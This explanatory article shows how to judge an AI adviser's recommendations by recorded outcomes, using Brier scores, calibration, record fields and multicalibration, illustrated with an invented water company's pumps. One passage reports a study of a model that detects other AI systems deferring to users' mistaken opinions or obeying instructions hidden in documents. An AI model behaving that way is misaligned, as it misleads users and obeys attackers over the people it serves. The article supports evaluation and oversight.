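# Judging AI recommendations by their recorded outcomes

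## What does it mean to check an AI's recommendations against their outcomes?

An organisation that takes advice from an AI system can record what the system recommended, what people then did, and what happened. With enough entries, the record becomes evidence about the system's judgement, which may be good on some kinds of question and poor on others. Most methods for analysing such a record come from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950, and Allan Murphy split it into parts in 1973. Medical statisticians, psychologists who run forecasting tournaments, and machine-learning researchers have since adopted these methods.

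One outcome is very weak evidence of whether an AI's estimate was right. Suppose a system gives a pump a 1% chance of failing and the pump fails a week later. The estimate may still have been right, since about one in a hundred pumps given that estimate should fail. We can detect wrong estimates only by comparing many of them with their outcomes.

### From a forecast to a recommendation

If an AI forecasts that a pump has a 5% chance of failing within 90 days, anyone can check the forecast, at least roughly, by waiting and counting failures among pumps given the same figure. A recommendation to replace the pump also depends on a judgment about how bad a failure would be compared with replacing it, which we can't learn by counting failures. A 5% chance may justify replacing the only pump that supplies a hospital but not one of three pumps that share a load.

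Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses the example of an umbrella to show how a forecast leads to a decision. Carrying the umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and being caught without it in the rain causes 3. If the chance of rain is p, the average annoyance is 1 − p from carrying it and 3p from leaving it at home, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 25%. A person who minds rain less should use the same forecast with a higher threshold. *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a guide from the European weather centre ECMWF, gives the general rule, which is to take protective action when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss at stake.

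Bad advice can come from a wrong probability or a wrong view of how bad each possible result would be. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) made a related distinction between a forecast's quality, which is how well it matched what happened, and its value, which is how much it benefited people who used it to make decisions. Outcomes bear most directly on quality. Judging value also requires someone to weigh how bad each result would be.

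### An invented water company

In this invented example, a water company has an AI system, the adviser, that makes 1,000 recommendations a year about its pumps. It recommends "keep running" 700 times, "repair" 240 times, "replace" 50 times and "shut down the station" 10 times. Each of these is a recommendation class, a group that the company judges together. With every recommendation, the adviser also gives the probability that the pump will fail within 90 days if left alone.

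The words "if left alone" give all four classes a common yardstick. They also make "keep running" the easiest class to score, because a company that follows this advice does leave the pump alone and can count the failures. Within the class the adviser used only two figures:

| Stated probability | Pumps | Failures implied | Failures seen | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 6 | 1.2% |
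| 4.5% | 200 | 9 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Whole class | 700 | 14 | 21 | 3% |

The 3% in the bottom row is the base rate: how often the event happens in the whole group.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Tetlock (2015) explains it in everyday terms in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar on the forecasting tournaments he ran for a US intelligence research agency. When a calibrated forecaster calls things 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. Höltgen's definition is more general and easy to apply to a record. It compares the sum of the stated probabilities over a set of cases with the number of events. For the 500 pumps, theसum is 5 and there were 6 failures, which is close. For the 200 pumps, the sum is 9 and there were 15 failures. The adviser's 4.5% looks too low, though if it were right, luck alone would still produce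 15 or more failures about 4% of the time.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The adviser has some of this ability, since the pumps it rated riskier failed at about six times the rate of the others.

An adviser can have either property without the other. For example, two advisers might assess a separate batch of 100 pumps, of which 10 will fail. The first uses only the base rate and gives every pump a 10% chance of failure. It is perfectly calibrated but can't help an engineer who has time to inspect only ten pumps choose which ones. The second gives 50% to each of the ten that will fail and 30% to each of the other ninety. It gives every failing pump a higher probability than any sound one, but its probabilities add up to 32 expected failures when only 10 occur, and an engineer who trusted the 30%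 figure would send crews to ninety sound pumps.

The second adviser is more useful because its error can be corrected. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical adjustments can, in principle, always correct a forecaster's calibration afterwards, but can't improve its ability to separate cases. Once the company notices that "50%" means failure and "30%" means survival, it can relabel the figures. It can't use identical 10% figures to tell the pumps apart. Barbara Mellers, who worked with Tetlock on the tournaments, called discrimination the most important component of the best forecasters' advantage.

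### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score puts both properties into a single number. For each case, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome y (1 if the pump failed, 0 if it did not) and square the gap. Then average over all N cases:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A score of zero is perfect, and lower is better. A forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to the sum when the pump survives and 0.9801 when it fails. Squaring the gap rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Tetlock's tournaments used the score because a forecaster who believes 95% can expect a worse score by announcing either 100% or 60%.

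On the batch of 100 pumps, the adviser that always states the base rate scores 0.09 and the one that finds every failing pump scores 0.106. The more useful adviser has the worse score, so the total alone is a poor guide. Murphy's decomposition separates what the total mixes together. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes it as

B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

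and the 700 "keep running" recommendations show what each part does.

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, or 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. It measures how mixed the outcomes are, and the adviser's skill doesn't affect it.

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a low value is good. For each group of equal forecasts, square the gap between the stated probability and the observed rate, and weight the result by the group's share of the cases:

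(500/700) × (0.012 − 0.010)² + (200/700) × (0.075 − 0.045)² = 0.00026

Nearly all of this comes from the 200 pumps at 4.5%.

Resolution is discrimination as the Brier score measures it. The weights are the same, but the gap now runs from each group's observed rate to the base rate:

(500/700) × (0.012 − 0.030)² + (200/700) × (0.075 − 0.030)² = 0.00081

A high value means the adviser's groups actually differ, and it lowers the score. The total is 0.00026 − 0.00081 + 0.0291 = 0.02855.

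Siegert shows that the same parts can be obtained by comparing the scores of three forecasters. The adviser as it stands scores 0.02855. The corrected adviser, which forecasts 1.2% and 7.5% in place of 1% and 4.5%, scores 0.02829. A forecaster that always states the base rate scores 0.0291. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls this kind of baseline the "(lazy) forecaster to beat", and the pump adviser beats it by only about 2%. Most of the score doesn't depend on the adviser, because 97 pumps in 100 will survive whatever anyone forecasts.

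Beating the overall average may be too easy a test. Siegert argues that the average is often a poor reference, and that the fair comparison is with whatever forecast people would use if they had no other. If a clerk with a list of installation dates could already pick out the 200 riskier pumps, the adviser adds little by identifying them.

The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores unsuitable for ranking the recommendation classes. If a quarter of the pumps in the "repair" class would fail when left alone, the uncertainty for that class would be 0.1875, more than six times the figure for "keep running". The "repair" score would probably be far worse even if the adviser judged those pumps just as well. It is fairer to compare the classes by reliability and resolution, or by the gain over a sensible baseline within each class.

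### Why a small error can matter a great deal

Even a reliability term as small as 0.00026 can matter if the predicted and observed failure rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold for repair. If a preventive repair costs the company £4,000 and always works, and a failure costs £80,000, that threshold is 4,000/80,000, or 5%. The adviser's prediction of 4.5% is just below it, so the advice is "keep running", but the observed rate of 7.5% is above it. Repairing those 200 pumps would have cost £800,000, while the 15 failures cost £1.2 million.

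The lazy forecaster, with its 3% for every pump, would also have left all 700 alone, so the uncorrected adviser was financially worth the same as no adviser. It had sorted the pumps well, but the sorting could not affect any decision until somebody corrected the figure. The correction was worth £400,000, if the 7.5% was not a fluke of that year.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case of the same kind from medicine, involving two models that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. Other researchers had tested both on 2 million British patients. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a random person who develops the disease received a higher estimate than a random person who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance. QRISK2 scored 0.771 and Framingham slightly higher, at 0.776,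 but Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206.

Calibration still matters, even if discrimination is preferred because it is harder to supply. A person who acts on a stated probability today relies on its calibration, and correction helps only people who have a record of past outcomes and have used it to adjust the probabilities.

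An AI's probabilities can be easy to correct. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports on an image classifier that distinguishes immature white blood cells, a possible sign of cancer, from other white blood cells. It was right about 94% of the time, but its probabilities were too close to 0.5 for a system that accurate. The researchers used a fixed formula to move them towards 0 and 1, which cut the reliability term from 0.036 to 0.005 and left accuracy unchanged.

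They then tested how seeing the probabilities affected people's judgement. Three groups of 100 novices practised judging cells while seeing the underconfident probabilities, the corrected ones or bare labels, and afterwards judged new cells without the AI. Only the group that had seen the underconfident probabilities became better calibrated, with its average reliability term falling from 0.063 to 0.041. The novices had started out overconfident, and seeing underconfident probabilities seems to have reduced this. The experiment covered only one task in one session with online recruits, but it is a reason to check separately whether an adviser's probabilities match events and whether people judge better after seeing them.

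### What "more trust" means

For the water company, trusting one class of recommendation more means checking it less, or giving the adviser more weight when an engineer disagrees with it. Trusting it less means the opposite. If an engineer now reviews all 700 "keep running" recommendations, the figures above give the company some reason to review only a sample of the 500 at 1% and keep reviewing all of the 200 at 4.5%. They give it no reason to review fewer "replace" or "shut down the station" recommendations, because it hasn't scored any of those yet.

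Good calibration also doesn't settle how many checks to drop. Six of the 500 pumps failed, and if the engineer's review would have caught most of them, the review may be worth keeping. That depends on how well people do without the adviser, which the adviser's score doesn't measure.

The "keep running" class is also unusually easy to score. When the company replaces a pump, nobody finds out whether the old one would have failed. Advice can change an outcome too. If a crew reads a warning and keeps the pump alive by easing its load, a sound forecast looks like a false alarm. Outcomes also come late, after 90 days for a failure and perhaps after years for whether a replacement paid for itself. The "shut down the station" class, where a mistake may be most serious, provides few outcomes because it has only ten recommendations a year.

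## What has to be written down for a recommendation to be scored later?

The water company could score "keep running" because it had recorded the adviser's probability before the 90 days began and because a pump failure is fairly easy to recognise. Much advice lacks a recorded probability, an easily recognised outcome, or both. For example, a manager who asks an AI system whether to change suppliers may get a suggestion and a page of reasons, but nothing that anyone could check a year later.

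A complete entry for one of the 200 pumps that the adviser put at 4.5% might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options considered | Keep running; repair (£4,000) |
| Chance of 90 days without failure | 95.5% if kept running; 100% if repaired |
| Recommendation | Keep running |
| Information available | Vibration readings to 2 March; service history |
| Resolution rule and date | Failure means flow below half the rated level for an hour or more, by the station's flow meter, between 3 March and 1 June |
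| Adviser version | Model 4.2, instructions of 10 January |
| What the engineer did and why | Kept it running; would have repaired it, but had no free crew until May |
| What followed | Motor seized on 20 April; cost £80,000 |

### What each field is for

The other fields help the company work out whether the advice was bad. If the file recorded only the recommendation and that the motor seized, the advice would look plainly bad.

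The record needs to list the options available at the time, so that the recommendation is compared only with actions that were possible. After a breakdown, people can always think of something that would have prevented it, such as a new pump, but the company may have had no new pump to install that week. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) define a decision problem by the available actions, the uncertain state of the world, the information the decision-maker receives about that state, and a rule that scores each action in each state. They applied this definition to 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers had concluded that people decided badly, but only 10 of those 39 had given people enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, to work out the best decision.

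Without the probabilities, the company can only mark the advice right or wrong, and a failed pump counts equally against the adviser whether the adviser gave a 1% or a 40% chance of failure. The rejected option needs a figure too. The costs in the previous section assume a 100% chance that a repaired pump lasts until June, and once this is recorded, a single earlier failure refutes it. A phrase such as "unlikely to fail" is a poor substitute for a number. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that forecasts in words lost a good deal of accuracy when readers interpreted the terms for themselves.

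The information field lets a reviewer judge the advice by the information the adviser had at the time. Advice given on 3 March could not have taken account of a rise in vibration on 9 March, but it should have taken account of readings that were already abnormal on 2 March.

A resolution rule is a written test, fixed in advance, for how the company will count the outcome. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that vague wording can make a forecast impossible to judge later, and that this problem is often worse over long periods. For example, if this pump had run at 60% of its rated flow for a week, an engineer who opposed the advice might call that a failure, while one who supported it might call it only a fault. Under the rule in the table, it is not a failure. The rule also needs a date, because every pump fails eventually.

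The record has to include the model's version because a supplier can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Suppose one model assessed 100 of the 200 pumps, and 5 of those failed, while its successor assessed the other 100, and 10 of those failed. Without the version, the record would show only the combined failure rate of 7.5%, not the 5% for the first model and 10% for the second.

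The engineer's reason changes how the company should interpret the action. Judged by the action alone, the entry looks like agreement with the adviser, but the engineer disagreed and had no crew to repair the pump. Repairing it would have been an override, a human decision that departs from the recommendation, and the outcome would not have tested the 95.5%.

Staff also have to fill in the last field when a pump keeps working, even though only breakdowns produce a report and an invoice. If they record only breakdowns, the company ends up with 15 failures and 185 blanks, and it can't tell a pump that kept working from one that nobody checked.

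### Scoring the probability and scoring the action

A complete entry allows two different scores. The Brier score applies to the stated probability, and for this pump it is (0.045 − 1)², or 0.912. The other score applies to the recommended action, which the company compares with a named alternative:

advantage = value obtained − value of the alternative

If the alternative is a £4,000 repair, a pump that keeps running without trouble costs nothing and has an advantage of +£4,000. The pump in the table cost £80,000, so its advantage is −£76,000. Over the 200 pumps at 4.5%, the advantages add up to −£400,000, the loss worked out earlier, or −£2,000 a pump. Over the 500 pumps at 1%, they add up to +£1,520,000, or about +£3,000 a pump.

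The choice of alternative can decide the result. If a new pump costs £30,000 and never fails in its first 90 days, the same 200 recommendations save £24,000 a pump compared with replacing every pump. Nobody would have replaced all 200, so this saving is meaningless. Before it knows the outcome, the company should name an alternative it would really have chosen, such as following its existing maintenance schedule.

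The formula uses two values, but the company normally observes only one. It could fill in the second here because it assumed that a repair costs £4,000 and always works. In some settings both values are observable. An investor who decides against a share, for example, can still look up its price. But when the company repairs a pump on the adviser's recommendation, it has to estimate the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under the option it did not take. A later section covers these estimates.

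Using both scores helps locate a fault. At the stated 4.5%, keeping the pump running had an expected advantage of £4,000 − 0.045 × £80,000 = £400 over repair. The recommendation followed from the adviser's own figure, so if it was wrong, the error was in the figure. If an adviser had stated 7.5% and still recommended "keep running", the error would have been in the recommendation, which didn't follow from a figure that gave an expected advantage of −£2,000. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, draws a similar distinction for AI systems that sort insurance claims, between whether a system's choices agreed with the outcomes and whether it combined probabilities and preferences according to a stated standard. The company can check the second before any outcome is known.

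### Good decisions that end badly

Neither score means much for a single pump. If the true chance of failure is 7.5%, advice to keep the pump running loses £2,000 on average, but 37 times out of 40 it will appear to have saved £4,000. If the chance is 1%, the same advice is sound, but once in 100 times it will appear to have cost £76,000.

People tend to judge decisions by such results even when they believe they shouldn't. In the first of five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician chose to operate. The students rated that choice 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and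 −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no also showed the bias.

The third experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, so raters had no reason to suspect, as students might with a physician, that the person choosing knew more than the description said. Forty people rated the choices from −30 to 30. Giving up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 averaged 7.5 when the man won and −6.5 when he lost. Ratings also depended on what the other option would have brought. Taking the sure $200 averaged 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

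The fifth experiment is the most relevant to trust. It asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 for a red card, and to say whether they would let the classmate choose again. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary one. After two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose, compared with only 3 of 29 after two losses. Yet the losing classmate had chosen better, because switching decks makes sense after drawing a black card from the unknown deck but not after drawing a red one.

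Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Unlike the students in 1988, most of them thought the outcome should count. The 44 who thought it should not still gave average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. The replication used a single scenario, but it suggests that telling reviewers to ignore the result won't be enough. The company could instead have engineers review some entries with the result hidden.

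Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, which is another reason to fill in the information field. They also accept that reviewers can learn something from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions, just as someone can learn what is in an unknown deck by drawing from it repeatedly.

A series of decisions helps because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. For one pump with a 7.5% chance of failure, the advantage of "keep running" has a standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from the average, of about £21,000. For the average over n pumps, the standard deviation is £21,000/√n, or £2,100 for 100 pumps and about £1,500 for 200. Halving the effect of luck takes four times as many decisions. Even with 200 pumps, an average loss of £2,000 per pump is little more than one standard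 deviation from zero, so the company has grounds to suspect the advice but hasn't proved it wrong. The formula assumes that the pumps fail independently. If one power surge caused eight of the 15 failures, the company has far fewer than 200 separate tests.

### A precedent from intelligence work

Few organisations have kept such a record for judgements with serious consequences. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, used one from the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit, where Barnes directed the analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. He had given them a set of terms with fixed numerical equivalents, so that "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. The numbers did not appear in the final reports, but Mandel explained in Policy Options that analysts used them as a reminder of what the terms meant, and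 that they later made it possible to score the forecasts.

The unit's reports from March 2005 to December 2011 yielded 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Of those forecasts, 1,943 had numbers, and the rest used words like "could" and "might" that were too vague to translate into numbers. Two experts from outside the division decided what had happened. They judged separate sets, except for 50 forecasts that both judged, and they agreed on 90% of those. For about a fifth of the numbered forecasts they could not give a clear yes or no, usually because the forecast was imprecise. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

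These forecasts did very well. Their Brier score was 0.074, while always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.240. About 94% were on the right side of 50%. The dropped cases don't explain the result. Including the unclear outcomes at partial values raised the score only to 0.090, and counting the vague forecasts as 50% raised it to 0.097.

The forecasts were mainly underconfident, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that making the probabilities more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They tested this correction on the same forecasts they fitted it to, so it would probably help less on new ones. They advise other organisations not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

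The precedent is weaker for recommendations than for forecasts. The analysts did not recommend policies, and the study left out conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which most resemble the pump adviser's "if left alone" prediction.

Later studies of intelligence and policy judgement had mixed results. Mandel and Irwin reviewed about a decade of Canadian work and again found high accuracy and underconfidence. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports. The reports stated their forecasts in words, so five other analysts read them and assigned probabilities. According to *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), these forecasts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*,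 notes that the analysts assigned the probabilities after stating their own forecasts on the same questions, so some of the error may be theirs. Recording numerical probabilities in the original reports would have avoided this doubt.

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* also reports on more than 60,000 estimates by 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When these officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. They were answering quick surveys, mostly about current facts, whereas managers and often colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts. The difference could come from the review, the questions or the people. Whatever the cause, a correction that suits one group could make another's forecasts worse.

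### Decision journals for AI agents

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that organisations keep "decision journals" for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as give advice. The journals record the context, the agent's reasoning, the policy conditions, the sources of its information, the resulting actions, and any human approvals, overrides and corrections. These overlap with several fields of the pump entry, but the list does not include a stated probability, a resolution rule or what happened in the world after the agent finished. In the paper's example of an agent that answers customers' emails, staff could look up who approved a reply but not whether it solved the customer's problem.

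Such a journal would help an organisation investigate an incident. But Cheng and colleagues also want people to be less directly involved in the work as an agent proves reliable, and to judge its reliability the organisation would need to know how the agent's decisions turned out.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026), a mathematical treatment of paid advice, comes closer to describing a scoreable record. Its design separates the advice as submitted, including its predictions, from the decision, which may draw on everyone's advice. The evidence for grading an adviser must come from outside that adviser's own report. For a plan to move a company's computer systems, the evidence could be hidden tests or a later audit. The pump entry meets this condition because staff read the outcome off the station's flow meter rather than asking the adviser what had happened.

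## How finely can recommendations be sorted into classes before the numbers run out?

Once the water company has a complete record, it can divide its recommendations by type of advice, station, season or anything else it wrote down. Finer divisions can expose errors that would cancel out in a larger group, but if the groups are too small, their results are mostly luck.

Suppose that next year the adviser gives 400 pumps a 4.5% chance of failure, and 18 of them fail. Half of the pumps carry clean water and half carry sewage:

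| | Pumps | Failures implied | Failures seen | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean water | 200 | 9 | 3 | 1.5% |
| Sewage | 200 | 9 | 15 | 7.5% |
| All | 400 | 18 | 18 | 4.5% |

The adviser looks perfectly calibrated overall, but its figure is three percentage points too high for the clean-water pumps and three too low for the sewage pumps. The company's repair threshold is 5%, so the overall figure supports leaving all 400 pumps alone, even though repairing the sewage pumps would have saved £400,000.

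### A detector that was calibrated only on average

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) found the same pattern in a real system. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, reads material and answers questions about it with probabilities instead of text. The researchers tested whether it could detect bad behaviour by other AI systems, such as deferring to a user's mistaken opinion or obeying an instruction an attacker had hidden in a document. They ran five small language models on 44 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, and used each benchmark's own scoring method to label the outputs that contained the failure. On 31 of the benchmarks, they could ask Jev a yes/no question from a common template and compare its probability of "yes" with the labels.

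They measured the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, sort the forecasts into bins by stated probability, find the gap between the average forecast and the observed rate in each bin, ignore the gap's sign, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of cases. For the 700 "keep running" recommendations in the first section, this gives

(500/700) × 0.002 + (200/700) × 0.030 = 0.010

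or an average gap of one percentage point.

With all 31 benchmarks pooled, Jev's ECE was 0.047. When it was calculated separately for each benchmark, the median was 0.168. Some of that error is due to chance, because even a perfect forecaster's results will differ a little from its forecasts. To measure this, the researchers simulated a perfectly calibrated Jev 1,000 times, drawing each label at random with the probability Jev had stated. The median ECE in these simulations was 0.074. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, Jev's real error was larger than in 95% of the simulations. Chance alone would produce an error that large on only one or two benchmarks.

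The main cause was that failure rates differed between benchmarks, from 12% in one on privacy to 94% in one on unsupported claims. Jev judged one case at a time, without information about how common failures were in that benchmark. Its average probability for a benchmark differed from the actual failure rate by a median of 12.5 percentage points. Over the whole pool, its average probability was 34% and the failure rate was 36%, so its overestimates and underestimates must have roughly cancelled out. The worst results were on social bias, where about 90% of the cases were failures and Jev's average probability was 35%. Guo and colleagues say the labels there measured something different from what Jev was asked about.

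Jev was still good at telling cases apart within a benchmark, with a median AUC of about 0.9, so a separate correction for each benchmark could remove most of the error. Finding that correction requires some outcomes from the benchmark itself. Estimating each benchmark's base rate from Jev's scores alone made its yes/no decisions worse. When the researchers used ten labelled cases per benchmark to choose the probability at which Jev should raise an alarm, the median F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, rose from 0.706 to 0.793. However, the same step made decisions slightly worse on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels.

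Most of the labels came from fixed rules or other language models, and some were faulty. The faulty labels probably don't explain the main result, since Jev's error also exceeded the simulated range on six of the eight benchmarks with validated labels. The study tested only one version of one model, on classification rather than advice. It still gives an organisation that takes AI advice good reason not to accept an overall calibration figure as evidence about any one class.

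### One recommendation belongs to many classes

Every recommendation belongs to many classes, which complicates judging each class separately. The pump whose motor seized in April was a "keep running" case and a 4.5% case. It might also have been a sewage pump, more than 15 years old, and the only pump at its station. Each of these classes has its own failure rate, and probability theory doesn't determine which is the right one to use. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

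At least five features could affect how much an organisation should trust a piece of advice: its topic, the stakes, whether the action can be reversed, the time horizon of the forecast, and how confident the adviser was. An adviser that is good on motors may be poor on control software. The company can later reverse a decision to keep a pump running, but not a decision to scrap it. If it used four topics, three levels of stakes, two of reversibility, three time horizons and five bands of confidence, it would have 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 360 classes. Its 1,000 recommendations a year would average fewer than three per class.

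Some divisions matter more than others because they change what people do. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) give an extreme example in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*. A forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half the days, which all turn out dry, and 49.99% on the other half, which all turn out wet. Anyone who rounds both figures to 50% will find the forecaster perfectly calibrated. But a person who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% will be wrong every day.

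The ECE of these forecasts, calculated without rounding, is about 0.5. The distance to calibration, which is how far the forecasts would have to move on average to become calibrated, is only 0.0001. The smooth calibration error, which also treats nearly equal forecasts as nearly the same, is similarly small. Hartline and colleagues regard ECE as the safer guide for decisions because, when the stakes are limited, the loss from trusting the forecasts can't exceed a fixed multiple of ECE, but it can exceed any fixed multiple of the distance to calibration.

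The pump company's classes should therefore not straddle a threshold for action. A band from 4% to 6% would mix pumps that the adviser recommends leaving alone with pumps that it recommends repairing. Separating forecasts of 1% from forecasts of 2% matters much less, since the company would leave those pumps running either way.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a way to avoid choosing one class. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination. Their example is a lender whose model gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. The figure may be right on average for the community but badly wrong for the members who could easily repay. A check on the whole community would miss this error, just as the check on all 400 pumps missed the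 problem with the sewage pumps.

The definition starts with a list of classes, which may overlap. Forecasts are α-calibrated on a class S if, for every value of v, the members of S that received the probability v have an average true probability within α of v. (The definition ignores up to a fraction α of the class, since some values of v may have very few members.) The forecasts are α-multicalibrated if they are α-calibrated on every class in the list. With α at two percentage points, the sewage pumps given a forecast of 4.5% would need an average true probability between 2.5% and 6.5%, and so would the old pumps given that forecast and those in every other class the company had listed.

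The paper also gives an algorithm for producing such forecasts:

1. Give every case a starting probability. The paper uses 50%, but the company could start from the adviser's own figure.
2. Take one class and one narrow band of probabilities, and find the members of the class whose current forecast lies in the band. Skip the group if it is very small.
3. Compare the group's average forecast with its observed rate.
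4. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, shift the forecast of every member by the size of the gap.
5. Continue through all the classes and bands until no group needs a correction. Then give all the cases in each band their average forecast.

The process has to stop because each correction brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount.

Suppose the company runs this on the 400 pumps with four classes: clean water, sewage, old and new. The first corrections move the forecast for clean-water pumps to 1.5% and the forecast for sewage pumps to 7.5%. Now suppose 100 of the sewage pumps are old, and 11 of the 15 sewage-pump failures were among them. The old pumps with a forecast of 7.5% failed at a rate of 11%, so the algorithm raises their forecast to 11%. It lowers the forecast for the 100 new sewage pumps to 4%, because 4 of them failed. The company would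 now repair the old sewage pumps and leave the new ones alone.

But that last step might be a mistake. If all the sewage pumps really had a 7.5% chance of failure, 11 or more of the 100 old ones would still fail about 13% of the time. The algorithm needs enough outcomes to avoid adjusting for differences that are due to chance.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a certain number of outcomes is always enough. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, it is

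log(number of classes) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest class's share of all the cases. The number of classes makes surprisingly little difference, since going from 20 to 400 only doubles the logarithm. Precision is what costs so much. Halving α multiplies the requirement by 45, and halving the size of the smallest class multiplies it by 2.8. With 20 classes, each at least a fifth of the cases, and a tolerance of three percentage points, the expression comes to about eight billion. This is a guarantee for the worst case and practice may require far less, but the water company can't rely on it.

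A weaker goal is for the average forecast to be right in each class, without checking every stated probability separately. That takes only log(number of classes)/(α²γ) outcomes, or about 17,000 in the same example, ignoring constants. Part of the difference comes from reusing outcomes. For the weaker goal, the company knows before it starts which groups it will test. In full multicalibration, the groups depend on the current forecasts, which earlier corrections have already fitted to the same outcomes. Collecting fresh outcomes for every correction would solve this but would require even more data. The paper's algorithm submits its current forecast for each group and receives only confirmation if the forecast is close enough. Otherwise it receives an answer with random noise added. Both features limit how closely it can fit chance patterns in one sample.

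The list of classes also has to be limited. A single pump counts as a subgroup, so calibration on every possible subgroup would require perfect forecasts.

### How many outcomes one class needs

Testing a single class takes far fewer recorded outcomes than guaranteeing the calibration of every class. Suppose the adviser says that one kind of advice succeeds with probability p₀, but the true rate may be a lower figure, p₁. The company wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time if the adviser is right, and detects the error 80% of the time (the test's power) if the true rate is p₁.

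If the adviser is right, the observed success rate over n cases will vary around p₀ with a standard deviation of √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). Only 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its centre, so the company should raise the alarm when the observed rate falls below

p₀ − 1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

If the true rate is p₁, the observed rate will vary around p₁ instead, with a standard deviation of √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n). For 80% of the results to fall below the alarm line, the line must be 0.842 standard deviations above p₁. It is therefore also equal to

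p₁ + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

For a stated rate of 95% and a true rate of 90%, the top line is 0.359 + 0.253 = 0.611. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 150 outcomes. The next table applies the formula to other cases:

| Stated success rate | True success rate | Outcomes needed | Failures implied by the stated rate |
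|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 150 | 7.5 |
| 99% | 98% | 800 | 8 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 8,000 | 8 |
| 95.5% | 92.5% | 350 | 16 |

In the first three rows, the true failure rate is double the stated one. The number of recommendations needed rises from 150 to 8,000, but the number of failures expected at the stated rate stays at about eight. As a rough rule, then, a class is large enough to reveal a doubled failure rate if at least eight failures would be expected in it at the stated rate. Detecting a smaller error requires a class with more expected failures. The last row is the pump company's case, with a stated rate of 4.5% and a true rate of 7.5%.

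The formula slightly overstates the power because it treats a count of failures as a smooth curve. With whole numbers, the 150 outcomes in the first row give a power of about 75% rather than 80%. Like the earlier formula for averages, it also assumes that the pumps fail independently.

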